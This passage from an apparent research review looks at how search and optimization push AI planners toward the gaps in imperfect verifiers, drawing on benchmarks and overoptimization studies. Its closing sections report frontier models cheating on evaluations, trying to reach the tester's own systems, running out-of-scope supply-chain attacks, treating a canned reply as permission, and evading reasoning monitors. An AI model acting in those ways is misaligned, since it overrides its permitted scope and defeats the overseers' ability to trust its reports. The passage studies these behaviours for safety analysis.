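*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut that promises a high reward. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because it has no data on the forklifts that pass through. Seeking reward therefore leads the robot to where the model is least reliable.

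Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified and that the system collect more data when its safety margin shrinks. Another option is to keep a set of models that all fit the data and accept a new policy only if it improves on the old one in every model, so that an error in a single model is not enough to justify the change. But existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

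The warehouse example shows how the danger can arise, but not how quickly it grows as the search gets stronger. An experiment could measure this by giving the same learned model to planners of increasing strength and to a policy trained in imagination, then comparing each one's predicted costs with its real costs. If the planners' estimates are noisy, the optimizer's curse predicts that the difference will widen as the planners get stronger.

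### Average limits and proofs about plans

A controller that satisfies an average limit can still behave very unsafely in some episodes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a standard benchmark for policies that learn from recorded data, which sets average cost limits of 5 or 10 depending on the task. Each trained policy runs for 20 episodes. With a limit of 10, a policy could have no cost in 19 episodes and a cost of 200 in the other, and still count as safe. The paper notes that its results do not establish safety in every state.

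In the point robot's goal task, Wagner and colleagues' method had an average cost of 18, which would satisfy Safety Gym's usual limit of 25. But 32% of its episodes contained at least one violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 56. A plan verifier that forbids violations would have to reject every one of those episodes, because safer plans can't offset a dangerous one.

Costs gather near the limit under a Lagrangian method because it adjusts its multiplier until the average cost matches the limit. A verifier that only accepts or refuses finished plans makes no such adjustment, so the measured costs of 19 or 20 against a limit of 20 do not imply that the plans it accepts will have equally small margins.

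Similar pressure could return if developers used refusals to tune the generator. Suppose they rewarded high loads in the grid example and adjusted a penalty until the verifier refused 5% of proposals. If the spread of loads did not change, about 22% of the released plans would lie in the gap. The developers would have unintentionally moved many accepted plans close to the limit.

Ray and colleagues defend limits by arguing that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing unsafe behaviour further brings no meaningful benefit. That is reasonable if the designer has set the limit correctly. If the verified limit is too generous, the policy must stay some margin below it to prevent harm, and a training method that treats all compliant behaviour as equally safe does not train the policy to keep that margin.

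Designers can instead build the margin into the limit. On the easier tasks in the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, policies trained with a limit of zero were significantly safer than those trained with a limit of 15, and earned nearly as much reward. Lowering a verified limit should likewise move a generator's plans away from the gap, if the generator's training responds to that limit.

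## What search around a language model adds

The trained robots stayed close to their limits because training kept adjusting the penalty for a violation. A language model that writes plans as text has no such penalty when it answers, and a single sampled answer may involve very little search. Operators often add search with a scaffold, which is software that asks the model for many candidate plans, scores them, returns feedback and keeps the best.

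Routing, scheduling and similar problems are a good test of what search adds. A plan must satisfy hard constraints before it is scored, so researchers can measure separately how often a model's plans meet them and how close those plans come to the best permitted one.

### How close a single answer comes

*FrontierOR* (2026) tests twelve language models on 180 problems taken from operations research papers. Each model writes a program from a plain-language description, and the program must solve five large instances of the problem. The model may fix crashes up to five times but gets no feedback on the quality of its solutions. The paper compares the results with those of Gurobi, a leading commercial optimization solver, which gets up to an hour per instance.

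The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, produced a feasible solution (one that satisfies every constraint) on 69% of instances. On 60%, its solution was also at most 1% worse than Gurobi's, and on 39%, it met both conditions and was at least as fast as Gurobi. The weakest model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, scored 9%, 8% and 4% on the same three measures.

Most of the shortfall in solution quality therefore comes from breaking the constraints or returning nothing. Of Claude Fable 5's feasible solutions, 87% were within 1% of Gurobi's or better, and the share for the other models ranged from 73% to 91%. Easier instances may partly explain these high shares, since a model that satisfies a problem's constraints has probably understood the problem. Gurobi's solutions are also not always the best possible. It had not proved its solution optimal on 52% of instances, and on those its proven bound typically left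 room for an improvement of about 24%.

Even so, these solutions are much closer to the maximum than one would expect from a planner that habitually considers only a few plans. They get this close because the model writes a program to do the search. Older models mostly called the Gurobi solver directly, while several newer ones more often wrote their own local search, which improves a solution through repeated small changes.

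A language model's ability to write an optimizer weakens the argument that sampled plans are safe because sampling is not argmax. The untrained grid planner seldom reached the gap, but a language model asked for the same plan might write three lines of code that maximize load subject to the verifier's limit. The operator would have drawn only one sample, but its load would be exactly 1.00. To estimate the risk, the operator would have to know how often the model uses an optimizer. The spread of loads it proposes without one would help little.

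Networks that build a solution directly, without writing a program, can fall much further behind. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested LEHD, a network trained to plan the shortest tour through a set of cities. On an established benchmark, its tours had a gap of 0.72% to the best known. The gap rose to 10% on the paper's easier test set, which has more varied maps, and to 77% on the harder one, which includes maps of up to ten million cities. A planner that is close to a maximizer on familiar problems can therefore be far from one on others.

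### What repeated attempts and feedback add

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) provides the clearest comparison of a model with and without search. It uses 40 past programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder, in which people compete to write the best program for a problem with no known exact solution. The score is a performance rating like those in chess, mostly between 0 and 3,500. The paper tests models in a one-shot setting, where they can try again only if their program fails to run, and in a setting where they revise their program for four hours and see its test score after each attempt.

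| Model | One-shot rating | Rating after four hours | Cost per problem, one-shot | Cost per problem, four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 769 | 1,217 | $0.01 | $2.14 |
| o4-mini-high | 841 | 1,520 | $0.04 | $7.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 832 | 1,352 | $0.47 | $11.13 |

Human contestants average 1,260, so revision raised two of the three models from well below the average contestant to above it. On a subset of ten problems, Imajuku and colleagues tested a heavier scaffold, which gave Gemini 2.5 Pro expert advice on standard techniques and had it explore many lines of improvement at once. It produced about 1,000 programs per problem for about $100 and reached a higher rating, 1,879, which would place it in the top 7% of contestants. With the advice but without the wider search, it reached 1,264. Nobody knows the optimum for these problems, so we can't tell from the ratings how much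 room for improvement remained.

The number of candidates a scaffold generates is a poor measure of how hard it pushes. In *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark of nine problems from fields such as chip design and airline scheduling, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 20% of instances on its first attempt and 65% within ten rounds of feedback. Three evolutionary scaffolds, which derive new programs from earlier ones, used the same model and generated hundreds of candidates each, but solved only 48% to 50%. They did not pass error messages or the checker's findings back to the model, so they kept patching the same flawed program.

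Feedback also removes the np limit on the risk from best-of-n. That limit holds only when every candidate comes from the base distribution, and the checker's messages shift the distribution of revised candidates. Ten independent draws from the grid planner give a 1.3% chance of an unsafe plan. If the scaffold instead reports that a load of 0.70 passed and that higher loads earn more, the model might propose 0.85, then 0.95, and reach the gap in three steps.

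*FrontierOR* tested three search scaffolds on its 50 hardest problems. Each used GPT-5.6-Sol to improve programs written by the strongest one-shot model, with a budget of 20 candidates per problem. On its own, GPT-5.6-Sol matched Gurobi in both quality and speed on only 9% of the hard instances. With the scaffolds, it raised the starting programs from 51% to between 76% and 78% on instances the search had not used. A model that rarely writes a good program in one attempt can still be effective in a search if a checker identifies what is wrong.

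Scaffolded models still perform unevenly. Feng and colleagues tested three scaffolds on eight types of problem and report average gaps to the best known solutions of 13% to 20%, or 19% to 31% on the hard instances alone. They count an infeasible answer as a gap of 100%, so a few failures raise the average considerably. If one answer in ten were infeasible, an average of 13% would mean that the feasible answers had an average gap of only 3% to 4%. One scaffold beat the best specialized solver on large delivery-routing problems but fell far short on the closely related shortest-tour problem. Feng and colleagues suspect that the models know many techniques but can't reliably judge which will work.

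Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) also identify consistency across problems as the weakest point in four such benchmarks in *The FrontierOR Challenge*. A scaffold may therefore press hard against the limit on one problem and never approach it on the next, so the average pressure could be misleading for any particular plan.

In mathematics, search around a language model has matched or beaten the best human results on some problems. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores their output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to problems where the goal is to find an object with the best possible value of some numerical property, and found that it often devised separate search methods for different phases. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward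 Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions across 67 problems and improved on several. Search of this kind can evidently do about as well as the best known results when a problem has a precise score and a fast evaluator.

### Resampling against incomplete tests

In all these scaffolds, the score rewards better solutions. A simpler scaffold only filters programs, sampling them until one passes a set of tests and then releasing that one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied how often the released program is wrong.

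The researchers used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises whose tests miss many mistakes. They treated the results of extended versions, which have far more tests, as the truth. Programs that pass the original tests thus represent the verified safe set, and those that also pass the extended tests the truly safe set. For most models, the researchers collected 200 programs per exercise on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

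When a model's first attempt was less often correct, a larger share of its programs that passed the tests were wrong, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. Models below a certain level of ability could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed were wrong. The effect came mainly from exercises with poor tests.

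Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model that shows why extra draws stop helping. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's smaller models, they estimated that 58% of the HumanEval exercises are easy and 42% are hard. A draw is correct 87% of the time on an easy exercise and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

On an easy exercise, a draw then has an 87% chance of being correct and a 3% chance of being a false accept, so about 4% of accepted programs are wrong. On a hard one, the chances are 13% and 22%, and 63% of accepted programs are wrong. These shares don't change with the number of draws, because the draws are independent. But easy exercises usually pass on the first draw, and those that need more draws are mostly hard. The table shows the results for the whole mixture.

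| Draws allowed | Correct program released | False accept released | Nothing released | Wrong share of released programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 0.6% | 28% |
| Unlimited | 72% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

From the third draw on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. Going from two draws to unlimited draws adds about 7 percentage points of correct programs and 11 percentage points of false accepts. If the harm from a false accept equals the benefit of a correct program, two draws is the best limit. If the harm is more than about five times the benefit, even the first draw does more harm than good on average, and the operator is better off not using the model.

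Measurements by Stroebl and colleagues support this. When they set the harm of a false accept at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models, even though they treated computing as free. False accepts rose steeply with more draws for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and they could not explain the difference.

Like any plain filter, this procedure does not favour programs near the edge of what the tests allow. The ten false accepts that Stroebl and colleagues inspected by hand were ordinary mistakes. One program rounded positive numbers down to integers, another failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow on large inputs. A verifier with a gap can therefore accept many bad plans even if the generator never searches for that gap, and here the risk was greater with weaker generators.

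If a planner in a guaranteed-safe system usually passes verification on the first or second draw but fails twenty times in a row on some task, correct plans for that task are probably rare, and the plan that finally passes deserves more suspicion than the others. An operator can limit this risk by capping the number of attempts and sending unsolved tasks to a person. The system loses little from the cap, because most of the benefit of resampling comes in the first few draws.

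These experiments tested models from 2024 and earlier on short exercises, so the percentages don't carry over to current systems. The arithmetic still applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong plans and to any mixture of easy and hard tasks.

### When the search fits itself to the check

Scaffolds that optimize a score add another source of error, because they can find programs that suit the particular cases used for scoring. *FrontierOR* shows how large this effect can be. It gave each search feedback from one instance of a problem, then ran the winning program on four others. In the table, a solution is competitive if it was feasible, at most 1% worse than Gurobi's, and at least as fast.

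| Program | Feasible, instance used in search | Feasible, other instances | Competitive, instance used in search | Competitive, other instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before search | 66% | 65% | 50% | 51% |
| OpenEvolve | 96% | 89% | 96% | 76% |
| EoH | 98% | 93% | 94% | 76% |
| CORAL | 100% | 96% | 98% | 78% |

Before the search, results on the first instance predicted results on the other instances almost perfectly. After the search, they overstated the share of competitive solutions by 18 to 20 percentage points and the share of feasible solutions by 4 to 7 points. On 7 to 10 of the 50 problems, depending on the scaffold, the program the search selected did worse on the other instances than the program it replaced.

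The search still did far more good than harm. Infeasible results on the other instances fell from 35% to between 4% and 11%, so most of what the scaffolds learned carried over to them. But an operator who judged the programs only by the score used in the search would have been even more overconfident than before. This gives some support to the concern that an engineer who measures a model's error rate on typical plans will underestimate it on plans selected by a search.

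A plan verifier has an advantage over these scaffolds because it checks each plan before release. A scaffold that tests a program on one instance uses it on the next without checking the new solution. If the operator runs the checker again on every solution, the checker rejects infeasible ones before they can cause an accident, unless it makes an error.

Numerical checks often contain such errors by design, because a computer can test only finitely many points and must allow for rounding. Suppose a mathematician wants a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average. The checker tests 101 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1. The function −sin²(100πx) equals zero at all of them and falls to −1 halfway between, so it passes with an average of −0.5. Multiplying it by a thousand lowers the average to −500, and it still passes. An ordinary function would rarely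 have this shape, but rewarding low averages pushes a search towards it.

A stricter checker can rule this out by limiting how steep the function may be. If the slope never exceeds 1 and the points are 0.01 apart, the function can fall by at most 0.005 between a point and the nearest midpoint. Requiring a value of at least 0.005 at each point therefore ensures that no function that passes is negative anywhere. However, the checker also rejects some valid functions that touch zero. The grid operator accepts the same tradeoff by lowering the verified limit below 1.00.

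Wang and colleagues use another kind of tightening in their competition, which starts in January 2027. Each program reports the value of its solution, and the organizers' checker recalculates that value from the decisions. The checker rejects the solution if the two values differ by more than a tolerance, usually 0.5%, and otherwise scores the recalculated value. If it scored the reported value, every team could gain up to 0.5% by overstating its result. The constraints also have a tolerance, typically 0.00001, and an optimizer that treats the tolerance as part of the limit will use it up. This is harmless on most problems, but a designer who knows the tolerance can subtract it from the limit beforehand.

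### Proof checkers and the statements they check

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception to their results. In their survey of earlier work, they class every proof checker as an oracle, a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer, so drawing more samples can only help. All the studies they put in this class are about mathematics, where the statement to prove is given in the problem and the model doesn't choose it.

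The description only partly fits a guaranteed-safe system, because the specification may omit a harm. Suppose a programmer wants a verified sorting program but specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly confirm that it does. The full specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

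How often the mistake matters depends on how the system around the checker selects programs. A language model that reads "sort this list" and imitates human programmers will nearly always write a real sorting program, and a plain filter will release it. But if the scaffold keeps the fastest program that passes the checker, it will select one that returns an empty list as soon as any candidate does, since no program is faster. The scaffolds in *FrontierOR* reward speed, so they depend on a checker that enforces every constraint.

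*FrontierOR* also suggests how easily a language model can omit constraints when it writes the formal version of a problem. The models had to work out the constraints from a plain-language description, and errors in stating them were one of the two most common kinds of failure overall. Typical cases left out a capacity limit or the rule that what flows into a point must flow out again. Constraint errors made up 39% of all errors for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35% to 46% for three weaker models. For Claude Fable 5, programming mistakes were the largest group.

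If a program omits a capacity limit from the problem it gives Gurobi, the solver will return the plan that would be best if the limit didn't exist, and that plan will often exceed it. In the benchmark, an independent checker with the correct constraints catches the error. If the AI had also written the verifier's specification and omitted the limit there too, the verifier would accept plans that exceed it, and the solver would tend to produce them.

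Building independent checkers took considerable work. The researchers had Claude Code extract a mathematical formulation from each paper and used it as the main reference for both the checker and the Gurobi program. They then ran each checker on Gurobi's solutions and repaired any disagreement. This step can't reveal a constraint missing from the shared formulation, because the checker and the solver would both ignore it, so 15 researchers in the field also compared every problem with its source paper over three weeks. The source papers described the constraints in detail, but a specification for open-ended work would have no such text to compare against.

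### When exact search made translation worse

Machine translation is a rare case where researchers could compare weak search with exact search on the same learned score. A translation network assigns a probability to every possible sentence in the target language, and the system is supposed to output the most probable one. There are too many sentences to try them all, so translation systems used beam search, which builds the sentence word by word and keeps only a fixed number of the best partial sentences.

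Stahlberg and Byrne's *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) presents a search method that always finds a translation model's most probable output but is too slow for practical use. Beam search missed that output for more than half of the sentences tested. Finding it often would not have improved the translation, because for many sentences the most probable output contained no words.

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each of 20 words has a probability of 0.7, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.08%, so an empty translation with a probability of 0.1% is more probable. A system that sampled from the network would return the empty translation only once in a thousand attempts, but exact search returns it every time, just as argmax always took the grid planner into the gap.

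The decline can begin well before the search is exact. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports English-to-German translation quality, measured by overlap with human translations, for different beam sizes (the number of partial translations the system keeps). Quality peaked at a beam size of ten. With wider beams, the translations became too short.

This is good evidence for Turner's claim that argmax can bring out errors in a learned score that a weaker search seldom reaches. The network had given empty sentences high scores all along, and the weaker search protected users because it happened to miss them. Someone who tested the system with ten partial translations and then bought faster computers to run a wider search would have made the translations worse while the score went up.

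These experiments scored translations by the network's own probability, with no separate verifier. A verifier could easily have rejected empty translations, but the search might then have settled on a one-word sentence, much as the cauldron-filling agent found another way to flood the building. The designers would have needed a formal definition of what counts as leaving something out to rule out short translations in general.

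## Whether stronger models push harder

The translation experiments widened the search while the model stayed the same. Replacing a planner with a newer one changes several things at once, and some of those changes may move plans away from the limit.

### Three ways to be stronger

A stronger model may have a better base distribution, so a single draw is more often a good plan. Its developers may also have trained it harder against a score. It may also be more persistent, working productively on a task for many hours instead of a few minutes.

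In the grid example, a better base distribution could make the planner safer. Suppose a newer model keeps the average load at 0.60 but halves the standard deviation to 0.05. Dangerous loads then start six standard deviations above the average, and the chance of an unsafe plan falls from 0.13% to about one in a billion. Training for high loads makes unsafe plans more likely, and with a penalty weight of 0.05 it raised their share to 14%.

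Persistence is risky even for a planner that doesn't favour high loads, because longer plans rely on the world model more often. At the earlier error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls from 90% for a plan of 100 steps to 37% for one of 1,000. A persistent planner can also use the verifier's responses to move gradually towards the limit.

A new commercial model usually combines all three changes, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one is responsible. Controlled experiments can vary them separately.

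### Optimizing against a learned score

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues with GPT-3 models are the usual starting point. The researchers needed to know the true value of every answer, but human ratings were too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, a network that scores answers. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

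The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficient a governs the early gain and b the later decline, and both differ by method. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If a were 1 and b were 0.25, the gain would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 draws, and return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it still held when they extended the runs to 60,000.

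Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's errors were independent and normally distributed, with the same variance as the true values, half of every increase in the proxy score would be real and the gold score would never drop.

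Larger proxies withstood more optimization, with b shrinking smoothly as they grew. The size of the language model being optimized mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gave better answers from the start and improved less, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The larger model therefore did not exploit the proxy more, even though it started from a better distribution.

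The researchers tested only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that could. Current models are far more capable, so the formulas are weak evidence about how those models would treat a verifier.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests that correcting the score during training helps. If developers collect fresh labels and retrain the proxy in k equal rounds, the predicted gain rises by b·d·ln k, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Correcting a world model between rounds of training might help in a similar way, though nobody has tested the formula on verifiers.

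Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that model size did matter. They studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones.

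As the KL divergence grew, quality again rose and then fell. Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point than the others, and its quality began to fall almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to this, and with one of the three training methods its quality showed little or no decline.

The smallest model also relied much more on length than the other two. Rafailov and colleagues measured this by how well an answer's length predicted the change in its probability during training. Tight KL limits strengthened the link at every model size. The researchers hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies on simple features of the data.

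The results may differ because Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while they enlarged the policy. In the methods that Rafailov and colleagues studied, the same network learns the preferences and writes the answers, so a larger network probably learns what people want more accurately. A guaranteed-safe system is closer to Gao and colleagues' experiment, because a new generator does not improve the verifier.

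### How much optimization the data support

A learned score can only guide a planner as far as its training data allow. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the benefit. Suppose the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of answers is relevant to any given prompt. If developers have M comparisons between answers and allow a KL divergence of K, the average gain over the base policy is at most

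σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the minimum is there because a policy close to a base that ignores reward can't be much better than that base. The second comes from the data, since M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of N normally distributed values is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean.

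With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 16,000 draws. Further search can't raise the upper limit on the gain. Ten times as many comparisons would add 2.3 nats, enough for about ten times as many draws, but would raise the limit by only 12%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each test prompt. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain reached, against 57% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the predicted curve. For the larger proxies, the tests favoured the predicted curve when the labels contained no noise. A reweighting method that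 imitates training with a KL penalty gave similar results.

This suggests that if a verifier's world model is learned from data, the amount of search it can usefully guide grows about as fast as the data, while the benefit from that search grows very slowly. But the formula limits the average gain and doesn't limit harm. The experiments also used a single 4-billion-parameter generator, so they don't show what happens when the generator improves.

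### Sudden changes with capability

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the damage grew smoothly with KL divergence. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found sudden changes as they made the policies more capable. They built nine flawed reward functions for four simulations covering traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. Depending on the simulation, their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest.

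With five of the nine rewards, more capable policies did worse on the true objective. In four of these cases, the decline came abruptly at a certain network size. In one traffic task, the policies controlled self-driving cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks slowed the other traffic slightly and merged. Larger ones stopped the self-driving cars on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left their passengers stuck.

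In most cases the flawed rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, so a designer who compared the two on ordinary behaviour would have had little warning. In one version of the video game, more training had a similar effect to a larger network. The true score first rose with the flawed score and then fell.

Four of the nine rewards caused no such decline. In another version of the game, designers rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised their true score, though some policies exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level. The effect of greater skill therefore depends on whether the flawed reward still favours good behaviour at that skill level.

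These policies learned from scratch by earning reward, whereas Gao and colleagues started from trained language models and compared two sizes at equal KL divergence. A larger network can also learn strategies that a smaller one cannot represent. An operator who measured the chance of a dangerous plan with one planner therefore can't assume that the chance is the same for its replacement.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

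An exact maximizer of the wrong objective makes the same kind of mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined whether language models fail like this or make different mistakes on each attempt. For most tasks they ran each model at least 30 times on the same problem and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. The paper's main statistic, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

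The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because harder problems take longer. But the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same problem, even though longer and shorter attempts were similarly accurate.

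Allowing the models more reasoning slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so length alone does not explain the pattern. Averaging several answers also helped, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. A system that acts in the world usually can't do this, since it can't undo an action and try again.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell, though that trend was noisy.

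Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer. A hand-written program stepped towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, and each network learned to predict the program's next step from its current position. The researchers then let the networks follow their own predictions. Larger networks got closer to the minimum, but as size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to pursue it over many steps.

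This supports Turner's doubts about argmax as a model of learned planners, since even networks trained only to imitate an optimizer did so imperfectly. But bias was measured only on tasks with a clear correct answer. Hägele and colleagues warn that if the training objective is wrong, the bias from that mistake may dominate as the other errors disappear.

Suppose the grid operator wants a load of 0.80, but flawed training has left the planner aiming for 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Variance makes up 31% of the planner's error, and 55% of the plans that pass the verifier are unsafe. If a newer model reduces the standard deviation to 0.02, total error falls and variance makes up 2% of it. However, 99% of the plans that pass are now unsafe. If the planner had aimed for 0.80, the same reduction in standard deviation would have cut the unsafe share from 14% to less than one in a million.

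Greater consistency therefore helps when the planner's target is safe and does harm when it lies in the gap. The models in this study date from 2025, and their errors on long tasks were still mostly scatter. Later models can work for much longer before they fail, so the share of errors due to scatter may have changed.

### Cheating in tests of recent models

Evaluators rarely control what recent models optimize or how hard, but do record how often the models break a test's rules. In such a test, the scorer acts as an imperfect verifier, and a forbidden solution that passes is a false accept.

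METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found in June that such solutions made it impossible to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reliably. The time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. A scorer that accepted every apparent success would have overstated the horizon more than twentyfold.

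METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. It noted that prompts and task wording can also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for rule-breaking in cybersecurity tests. All five models tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the rate did not rise steadily with capability. AISI concluded that the details of training matter as well as capability.

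The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, based on 475 runs per model. The differences among OpenAI's three models could be due to chance, even if every run counts as independent, but the difference between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

These rates are lower bounds, because the monitoring model may miss some cases. The danger can also change while the rate stays constant, as one incident shows. AISI had misconfigured a task, leaving it with no permitted solution. The model kept looking for another way and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. AISI reports no damage, but says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system.

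### Actions outside the permitted scope

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI later gave OpenAI models a security task in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the task's scope. The rate of completed attacks rose sharply between generations, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 6.3% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The table lists these results beside the cheating rates.

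| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | – |

From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheating rate barely changed, while the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 6.3%. This may be partly because the cheating rate counts attempts, whereas completing an attack also takes skill. Astra's higher rate could reflect a stronger tendency to leave the permitted scope, a greater ability to finish what it starts, or both.

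AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. When AISI stated the scope more clearly in the instructions, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

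OpenAI's results suggest the opposite. Its system card for Astra describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In one test that simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered 34 serious warnings and Sol triggered 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. However, Astra triggered more warnings than Sol for searching for login credentials.

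Both sets of results could be accurate. Serious warnings came up in roughly one in 1,600 of Astra's coding tasks, and most of those tasks probably offered little reason to break a rule. AISI drew on earlier incidents to build situations where a model might break one. A model can behave better in routine work but worse in rare situations that reward persistence, and the cases that matter most to a verifier would then be hard to see in a planner's average record.

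A lower rate can also be misleading if newer models have learned to avoid detection. METR said it might become more worried about misalignment if future models showed far less visible misconduct. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning in adversarial tests, mostly ones that told them to try. OpenAI does not claim that this explains Astra's better record.

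AISI declared a security incident after finding that agents had acted outside the limits of its tests, then reviewed 122 runs and found 19 such actions. It traced 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which took part in 43 runs, and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in 35. Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in the other study. The tests differed, so these results don't establish that Mythos 5 is worse, but a low rate for one model doesn't guarantee a low rate for its successor.

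### Long tasks

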